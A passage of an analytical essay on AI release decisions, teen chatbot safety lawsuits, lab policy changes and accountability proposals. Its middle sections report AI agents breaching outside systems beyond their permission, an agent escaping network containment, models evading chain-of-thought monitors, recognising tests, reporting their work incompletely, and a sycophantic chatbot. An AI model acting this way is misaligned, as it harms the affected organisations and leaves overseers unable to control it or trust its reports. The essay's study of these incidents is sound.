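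Publicity clearly affected when OpenAI announced these measures. Vaishnavi J (2025), in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, counted three posts about teenagers in two weeks, and one set of announcements came out on the day of the Senate hearing. But the weakness in long conversations was a real fault that OpenAI had reason to fix whether or not anybody sued.

### Character.AI's under-18 rule

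Character.AI went further and stopped offering open-ended chat, its main product, to users under 18. They made up about 10% of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The company limited them to two hours of open-ended chat a day from 29 October 2025 and ended their access to it on 25 November. They can still make videos, stories and streams with its characters, according to the Australian online safety regulator, eSafety.

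The company attributed the decision to news reports and to feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents, which it said had raised questions about how open-ended chat affects teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If the conversations themselves are the danger, a better filter won't remove it, so refusing the whole category makes sense. But the company gave no new measurement of harm. The decision came after a year of lawsuits and a day after two senators had proposed a ban, so fear of blame probably played a large part in it.

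The approval threshold helps explain why Character.AI refused teenagers and kept adults. In the earlier example, an executive with half of the benefit and 5% of the harm would approve a system with up to a 9% chance of serious harm. If teenagers spend so little that the executive gets only 10% of the benefit from serving them, and lawsuits have raised the executive's share of the harm to 50%, the threshold for teenagers falls to about 0.2%. That is below the 1% that suits everyone affected, though that threshold should also be lower for teenagers if the chatbots do them more harm or less good. OpenAI had more to lose by refusing teenagers, because many use ChatGPT for schoolwork and could become lifelong customers.

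The refusal also carried risks. A bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that some teenagers might harm themselves when they lost their chatbots, and asked the state to issue a public service announcement (KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*). Character.AI consulted specialists and reduced teenagers' hours gradually. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that others doubted the company could reliably tell who was under 18.

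### Looser rules for adults

Adults who lost something because of OpenAI's caution could see the loss and complain, as people with AIDS once did to the FDA. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users attached to the older model protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. In September, others complained that ChatGPT switched them to a stricter model whenever a conversation became emotional.

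On 14 October, seven weeks after the Raines sued, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, and that this made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. He said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now relax the restrictions in most cases. A new version would have more of the personality people had liked in GPT-4o, and from December verified adults would be able to generate erotica.

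OpenAI carried out the first part in November with GPT-5.1, which had a warmer tone and a choice of personalities. In February it permanently withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It postponed the erotica from December to early 2026, postponed it again in March, and shelved it indefinitely later that month. OpenAI said the March delay was because other improvements mattered to more users. That may be true, but it is also an easier reason to give in public than fear of another lawsuit.

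The complaints were evidence that the restrictions had drawbacks, but weaker evidence that they were too strict. Some of these users missed the same model that plaintiffs called dangerously sycophantic, and OpenAI had learned in April that users' approval can badly mislead a release review. Altman's claim about mental health needed separate evidence, and OpenAI published some of that evidence two weeks later.

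### Families and states in court

The seven suits filed in November 2025 alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). If the allegation is true, managers had overruled the same kind of warning a year before the faulty update.

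In February 2026 a California judge coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in San Francisco (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026) put the number at 33 on 1 December.

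OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would free it from the stricter rules for products. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1974 that people who claim strict liability may present a manufacturer's later safety changes as evidence of a defect, although such changes may not be used to prove negligence. If ChatGPT counts as a product, the families could therefore use its parental controls to help prove that the version without them was defective. The court thought its ruling was unlikely to make companies put off safety changes, because a mass producer that leaves a fault in place will face many more suits.

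After the families sued, governments took legal action too. Florida's attorney general had opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI by 1 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). In June, Florida became the first state to sue the company. The Canadian province of British Columbia sued in September. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

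The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving consumers by claiming that ChatGPT was safe when it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also object to OpenAI's collection of children's data and the conduct of its autonomous agents. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states' claims about agents rely on OpenAI's own admissions. A company can respond to a charge of deception by making its product safer, but also by promising less or admitting less. As with Cruise, the law has to penalize concealment more heavily than disclosure if companies are to report honestly.

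The potential cost is large. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram, then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. OpenAI says it protects young people better than many other AI products do, and that it wants industry-wide policies. If the same rule bound every company, OpenAI would lose less by refusing to approve a system, because teenagers could no longer switch to a less careful competitor.

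### Did users become safer?

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections, in August 2026. All the harms described by the states suing OpenAI may have happened before then, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). But in October the watchdog group Common Sense Media said some of the new protections did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until they did.

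In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its users, or about 1.2 million out of 800 million, had conversations in a given week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also reported that its updated model responded acceptably in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. This is good evidence that the replies improved by OpenAI's standards, but the tests did not measure what happened to the people who received them.

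The number of lawsuits doesn't show how chatbots affect the suicide rate, because families often sue long after a death and publicity brings more of them to lawyers. The number of deaths among users is also hard to interpret. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. At the world's average suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000 a year, about 45,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. A few dozen court cases couldn't show whether a chatbot had raised that rate by 1%, adding about 450 deaths a year, or lowered it by 1%, preventing as many.

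Safeguards can also fail to reach the people who need them. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced parental controls and begun using age prediction. His family alleges that ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services after he expressed suicidal thoughts. His father said they had felt he was safe and "were not worried". Parents who see no danger have little reason to turn on parental controls. This case doesn't show how often the safeguards succeed.

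Character.AI's rule reduced the company's liability, because a teenager who moves to another chatbot becomes another company's risk. Its effect on harm depends on what about two million young people did next. Some may have spent more time with friends, and others may have lied about their age or found a chatbot with weaker protections. Character.AI's records can't show which of these happened, just as surgeons' published death rates left out the patients they had turned away.

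California's 2025 law requires companion chatbot companies to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they refer users to crisis services. More referrals could mean that more users are in distress or that the software has become better at detecting it. Character.AI's age limit would allow a better test. In November 2025, the company cut off users who were 17 but not those who had just turned 18, and the two groups were otherwise much alike. With the company's help and proper consent, researchers could contact both groups and compare their later use of other chatbots and their rates of treatment for self-harm.

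## AI laboratories that loosened their rules and then withheld models, 2025–2026

OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their safety policies in 2025 and early 2026, which gave them more room to go ahead with risky models. In the second half of 2026 both companies paused training, and OpenAI held back a model it had been about to release. The policies only partly explain these decisions, because they leave the final judgement to the companies' leaders.

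### From a test result to a release decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers the dangers of biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up the development of better AI. For each danger, OpenAI tests whether a model is "High", meaning it could make an existing route to severe harm easier to follow, or "Critical", meaning it could open a new route. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it judges that safeguards have reduced the risk enough. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. A committee of the board oversees the leadership's decisions about safeguards.

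Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, tied the company's decisions more closely to test results than its current policy does. Anthropic sorted models into safety levels by what they could do, and promised to pause if a model reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready. Since February 2026, it has instead published regular risk reports that weigh its models' abilities against its safeguards.

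At both companies, a test result can prompt a debate about safety, but senior executives must still decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Those executives are also responsible for the company's revenue.

### How the companies gave themselves more room

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 and removed persuasion, such as large-scale political manipulation, from the dangers it tracks. It also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, would announce any adjustment, and would keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, objected that OpenAI had quietly dropped a commitment to test customised versions of its models.

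The rule about rivals makes some sense, because withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, as OpenAI found with GPT-2 in 2019. But it also ties a company's standard to its least careful competitor, and two companies with the same rule could each cite the other as justification.

Anthropic made a narrower change in May 2025, days before it released Claude Opus 4. It had promised strong protection against theft for models at the next safety level, but it now excluded theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees who already had access to the systems storing the model. The timing suggests that Anthropic relaxed the rule to meet its release date, although it also gave Opus 4 stricter safeguards without being sure the model needed them.

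In February 2026 Anthropic went much further and dropped its promise to pause. It would now delay development only if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that stopping would help nobody if competitors carried on. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, replied that companies had created this race themselves by stalling regulation for years. *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* quotes him as telling Axios that the race "might not have escalated" if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

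Kaplan and Tegmark could both be right. A company that stops alone may achieve little, and it may also have helped create the conditions that make stopping useless. But the old promise let outsiders check whether a company had stopped when it said it would, so a company that continued would have had to explain a broken promise as well as a risky decision. Outsiders can learn more about the danger from a risk report, but the report doesn't commit the company to stop at any particular point.

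### Agents that entered other organisations' systems

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 began inside a security test of an unreleased system. According to 杨's Chinese financial news report, *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, the company took about a week to discover it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that the company already had monitoring tools that could detect a model's intentions. It had not used them on this test because it had underestimated the system. OpenAI froze some research projects and restarted them one at a time under tighter controls.

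In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly discounted signs that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

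The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that Anthropic found three of the cases by reviewing the records of more than 141,000 test runs. Two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks.

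In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer. One found developer keys for Department of Education data, and another reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that neither agency found harm to its systems or a leak of private information. Transluce, an independent evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the Department of Education's website, but OpenAI had not confirmed this.

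The number of disclosed incidents is a poor guide to which company is safer, because victims often noticed nothing. A company that searches 141,000 records will find more incidents than one that searches none, and will therefore appear less safe. Officials and lawmakers can demand answers only about incidents they know of, so a company that fears blame has a reason to search less thoroughly.

### GPT-6 Astra and its successors

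On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" a Critical rating for its upcoming model Astra because the model had done so well in tests of hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). These results were a separate reason for concern, since OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, so OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

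OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August) gave the breach and the Astra results as the company's two main reasons for slowing down. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The company had also set up monitoring meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reported that OpenAI estimated this monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it watched.

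OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after confirming that the model warranted a Critical rating, the company's first. It had begun to suspect this less than four weeks before the release. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, selected organisations got the model immediately and paying customers got it over the following days, but only a small group of trusted testers kept access to its most powerful hacking abilities.

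The test results partly supported the release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test, informed by the Hugging Face breach, that gives a model a very hard or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra also set off about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as Sol.

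But Astra was harder to supervise. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra controlled this reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also listed a limit on its results, which is that models can show signs of recognising that they are being tested. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the card that finding no failures in these tests did not establish reliability in other settings.

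A test is much less informative if unsafe models can detect it. Suppose half of all candidate models are unsafe, every safe model passes, and 10% of unsafe ones pass by luck. A model that passes has about a 9% chance of being unsafe. If unsafe models can detect the test and behave well during it, so that 60% of them pass, that chance rises to about 38%, even though the passing model's score is the same.

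OpenAI's new containment failed on 20 September, when an agent in training got past the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. A monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, 北京商报 reports. This was much faster than in July, when a breach took a week to discover. But the monitor only detected the escape, and the security upgrades meant to prevent it were insufficient, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026).

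On 25 September OpenAI paused the training and testing of its latest models, while ChatGPT kept running. It abandoned the training run in which the agent had escaped and planned to start a new one. Condon reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged.

Three days later OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had been about to release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI's researchers worried that it would act without permission. They also worried about how honestly it told users what it had done.

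Several outside experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but said OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford University wanted independent oversight of such decisions and warned that training a model to do better on the test it had failed would not necessarily fix the underlying problem.

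OpenAI withheld only part of the 6.1 series. Its *Deployment safety* page lists a safety report for another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra. If OpenAI had been afraid to release any new model, it would probably have withheld Terra too.

### What had changed by GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it had held back GPT-6.1. By then it had tightened its controls on internal use and changed which high-risk requests the model would refuse. But it did not report a general improvement in behaviour over GPT-6 Astra, the model it had released in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the main findings from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026):

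| Question | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Does it behave as intended? | Similar on most tests |
| Does it report honestly on its work? | More likely to leave out obstacles it knew about |
| Does it notice that it is being tested? | More signs that it does |
| Can monitors follow its reasoning? | Better at evading them in some tests |
| Could it speed up AI research? | First model OpenAI released with a High rating |

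Mowshowitz, a blogger who often criticises AI companies, argues that similar scores amount to a decline, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them. The result on honest reporting is especially awkward for OpenAI because problems in this area were one of its reasons for withholding GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than GPT-6.1, but only comparing the two on the same tests could show whether OpenAI had fixed the problem or lowered its standard for release.

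Outside testing led OpenAI to change the model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, got access on 26 October and found that an early version rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of dangerous biological orders. That version lacked the separate filters that OpenAI adds to its public products. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio delivered its final report four days before the release, which left OpenAI little time to act on any new findings.

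### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced three restrictions. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that block misuse. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using that model in research on making later ones more capable.

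Amodei said that Anthropic had decided to require better protection against theft of the model and a higher standard of alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as its makers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he denies that any incident, or credible suspicion of one, caused the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

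The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much smaller effect on safety. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the group used a model to estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 6% of the six weeks, though it thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep working during the delay, so training can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November.

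The 14-day wait could do more because it slows the research itself. The group predicts that if Anthropic applied it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days, which the group expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

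These forecasts depend on uncertain assumptions about how fast AI will improve AI. They also measure only lost time. Six weeks may be long enough to fix a security flaw that could have let someone steal a model, and preventing that theft could matter more than a few days' delay. Still, the estimate is a good reason not to judge how cautious a company is by how long it pauses.

### Evidence, blame, politics or money

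Each decision came at a time when the company had both learned something and come under new pressure:

| 2026 | Decision | What the company had learned | Outside pressure or incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announces its first training pause | An undetected breach and Astra's hacking ability | Publicity about the breach, investors unhappy with growth |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | Better behaviour but weaker monitoring | Anthropic, Meta and Google announce models the same week |
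| 25 September | OpenAI pauses training again | An agent escaped despite the upgrades | Disclosures about government websites |
| 28 September | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not meet its standard | White House meeting the next day |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces its delay | AI was speeding up its own development | Recent stock market debut, calls for new laws |

Evidence explains OpenAI's August slowdown well. The company wrote its rule for Critical models in 2025, before anyone could blame it for Hugging Face, and Astra's results triggered it. Fear of blame may still have made managers readier to admit that they could not rule out a Critical rating. Altman said that no single event had caused the pause. According to 杨, he pointed to research findings that had built up as models gained abilities faster than expected and showed varying degrees of misalignment.

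The September pause is harder to explain by evidence alone, and publicity seems to have affected its timing and perhaps its scope. The escape on 20 September was less serious than the July breach, and OpenAI caught it quickly. But it was the second containment failure in three months, and the company had just spent weeks trying to prevent one. OpenAI announced the pause five days after the escape but only hours after disclosing its review of the government website incidents.

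It is unclear whether GPT-6.1 failed a standard that earlier models had passed or OpenAI had raised the standard. OpenAI approved GPT-5.6 before the test inspired by the Hugging Face breach existed, and GPT-5.6 overstepped its limits in nearly half of that test's trials. If GPT-6.1 behaved better than GPT-5.6 on the same tests, OpenAI must have become stricter, either because it now understood how much harm such behaviour could do or because another breach would have been hard to defend. If GPT-6.1 behaved worse, the old standard might have been enough to prevent its release.

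Lawmakers were urging the companies to slow down, but President Trump told reporters that week that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", as Condon reports. Holding back a model the day before AI executives met Trump could have pleased Congress and irritated the White House. In November, Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift and that calls for new restrictions were building. A company that expects regulation may benefit from showing restraint first and then asking for laws that bind its rivals too.

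Some observers suspected that OpenAI had a commercial motive for slowing down. 刘 reports that in August people online wondered whether its pause was marketing or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly, and outsiders could not easily tell. OpenAI also seemed short of computing power, and by 11 September it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Less training could have freed some computing power for customers. But OpenAI's quarterly loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and its revenue of $6.7 billion was well behind Anthropic's $11.5 billion. A company in that position needs new products, so it is harder to explain the refusal to release GPT-6.1 as a way to make money.

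Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that caution can benefit a company. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which safety practices attract talented staff and so push other companies to copy them. Caution may also attract customers, since Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart after the company refused demands from the Pentagon.

Such gains lower the approval threshold by reducing L, the loss from refusing. The executive in the earlier examples, who receives half of the benefit and bears 5% of the harm, would approve a system with up to a 9% chance of serious harm if refusing lost the executive nothing. If refusing meant losing a fifth of the total benefit to a rival, the threshold would rise to about 13%. If refusing instead brought recruits and goodwill worth the same amount, it would fall to about 5.5%. An executive who wanted only to make money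 could therefore become more cautious if enough people rewarded caution. The pause that Altman discussed with staff in September, which rival laboratories would join, would also reduce L.

The timing of Anthropic's announcement invites suspicion for a different reason. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that it came 11 days after the company had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut. Announcing the delay before the sale could have made investors nervous. But Anthropic took a risk by telling new shareholders within two weeks of the sale, and it had mentioned the delay to Axios several days before Amodei's essay. The company was also in a strong position to wait. Its February policy reserved delay for when it led the AI race, and by November it could plausibly claim to be leading.

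Evidence could still have prompted the delay, even though Amodei denied that an incident did. On 5 November METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). Faster progress leaves less time to find faults, and a more capable model can do more harm if it is stolen or misbehaves. A larger H in the threshold justifies more caution even if nothing has gone wrong and nobody fears blame.

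### What employees told Axios

Executives also have to answer to their employees, who know far more about the models than regulators or reporters do. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November. Mills reported that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests, these models had been hard or even impossible to contain or control.

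Some staff thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models. Staff also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. Researchers who understood what a release would mean said they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, and several employees thought their leaders no longer appreciated how serious the risks were. OpenAI answered that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

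The anonymous sources may not be typical, because worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. Their fears about profit are also predictions, and OpenAI had listened to its researchers' concerns about GPT-6.1 in September. In 2023, however, Google released Bard even though its reviewers had recommended blocking it. Staff now have more ways to punish executives for ignoring them. They can resign, as some at OpenAI had by September, or talk to the press, and these researchers are hard to replace.

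Pressure from colleagues is still a form of accountability, and it can make executives cautious out of fear of blame. An executive who withholds a model to stop colleagues from leaving has not necessarily learned anything about its safety. But these colleagues have seen the test results, so their objections are better evidence of danger than public anger is. Inside a laboratory, the people most likely to blame an executive are often the ones who supply the evidence, so it is hard to separate fear of blame from concern about safety.

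### The risks of a model kept inside the company

Withholding a model protects the public from misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the breach of Hugging Face or the break-ins by Claude, which happened during testing. OpenAI acknowledged in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. An agent can do harm once it is connected to the outside world, which can happen long before any customer uses it.

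A withheld model can also be stolen, and a thief could remove its safeguards. Staff may use it to write the company's code, including the code that monitors other models, so a fault in one model could weaken the checks on the next. If a withheld model helps researchers build its successor, the company can move on to a more dangerous model without releasing the first. Anthropic's 14-day wait addresses this risk. Fewer outsiders examine a model that stays internal, so faults like the one SecureBio found may last longer.

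The simple approval threshold assumed that refusing a system leads to no harm. Suppose instead that a withheld model still has a probability r of causing serious harm through internal use, and let p be the total probability if the company releases it. Leaving aside what the company gains from internal use, release is worthwhile for everyone affected when (1 − p)B − pH is larger than −rH, that is, when

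p < (B + rH) / (B + H).

With a benefit of 1, a harm of 99 and an r of 0.5%, the threshold rises from 1% to about 1.5%. A model with a total risk of 1.2% would be worth releasing if the only alternative were to keep using it in secret, because withholding it would reduce the risk by only 0.7 percentage points. Stopping internal use as well would remove all of the risk. A choice between releasing and withholding a model therefore leaves out what may be the safest option, to stop using the model or not to train it.

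OpenAI's framework partly addresses this problem by requiring safeguards during development for Critical models. For Astra, OpenAI encrypted copies of the model, restricted its use at first, required it to pass behaviour tests before wider internal use, and monitored its work so that a person could stop it. These measures are only as effective as the monitoring, which Astra could sometimes evade. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Internal use still appeals to an executive worried about blame, because customers can't complain about a model the public has never seen.

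## Proposals to judge the decision and not only its outcome, 2025–2026

When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders could not tell whether the model had failed an old standard or a stricter new one, because the company had released too little information about how it decided. Several recent proposals would require approvers to write down their reasons or let outsiders inspect them. If the proposals work, approvers' risk of blame will depend more on how carefully they decided and less on luck.

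### A record made before the decision takes effect

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or uses advanced AI to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do when they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

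An answer must include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stopping procedure that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never used or tested one can meet the last requirement by admitting it. These requirements are meant to rule out answers that a communications department could write.

Another proposal is to record each important decision before anyone acts on it. For a model release, the record would name whoever supplied the evidence, whoever challenged the decision and whoever made it, and state whether the company could still reverse it. Staff would later add what happened. The record would also cover earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, because these can determine the release decision long before the final meeting. An outside supervisor would read the full record.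 The public would get a summary that named the decision-maker but not the challengers, so that junior staff could object safely.

The proposal might have changed how Google handled objections to releasing Bard. Two reviewers recommended blocking the release, and people familiar with the process said their manager removed the recommendation. Under the proposal, the objection would have been on file before the launch, with a written answer and the name of whoever overruled it.

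Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against records that have no consequences and against objections that staff log only after the decision. A late objection shows that somebody disagreed, but not that the disagreement could have changed the decision.

The evidence for the proposal is mostly analogy. The paper lists fifty older mechanisms, including the cord that any Toyota worker can pull to stop the production line, but calls them "principles, not proof". Three of the four authors also work on tools for this kind of review.

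### Would a named owner become a scapegoat?

A person named as the owner of a decision may take the blame for a whole institution's failure, or refuse every system to avoid blame. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that naming an owner keeps responsibility from being lost in a committee, and that the record shows what part everyone else played. A review that judges the decision by what was known at the time would protect an owner who had decided reasonably. They admit that this reduces the problem but does not remove it.

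We can use the approval threshold to estimate how much blame such a review would have to remove. The official in the earlier examples got 5% of the benefit and, after a scandal, bore all of the harm, so the threshold was about 0.05%. A sole named owner could be in the same position. If a fair review removed 80% of the blame from owners who had decided carefully, their threshold would rise to about 0.25%. To reach the 1% that suits everyone affected, the review would have to remove 95% of the blame, or the owner would also have to get more credit for good approvals.

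Reviewers may find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the same medical decision as worse when they learned it had turned out badly. Reviewers could avoid this bias by reading records without knowing the outcomes, but that is hardly possible after a famous disaster.

The proposed review also starts only after a serious harm or a credible sign that the process failed. A wrongful refusal seldom produces either, so an owner who refused everything would rarely face a review. The reply therefore addresses scapegoating better than excessive caution. The review may not improve judgement either, because in experiments process accountability helped mainly with simpler tasks.

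### What developers have promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy got 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment. Saying that the company "may" do something earned less than saying it will. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

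The companies did best at explaining how they make decisions. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for a "go/no-go" protocol, which sets out how the company decides whether to proceed. Only G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, had a dedicated risk committee of managers. Meta and Amazon got partial credit, and the other nine scored zero. Eight companies scored 25% or less for a clear commitment to halt development if their safeguards proved inadequate. Even where readers can find out from a policy who will decide, they often can't tell what would lead to a refusal.

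The scores measure what companies have written, so a careful company with a short policy can score lower than one that breaks detailed promises. The researchers also checked whether a process existed, not whether it was any good. They work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped write G42's policy. They took their criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, and three of that framework's authors also worked on the scoring. They assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The missing committees may matter less than the zero scores imply, because committee members who share the blame can accept more risk than any of them would alone.

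California requires large AI developers to publish safety policies and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their own policies. This may discourage developers from making precise promises, which are easier to break than vague ones, although it is unclear what counts as a violation.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outsiders can check a company's private practices only if it gives them access. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic said evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR staff got company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish,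 according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

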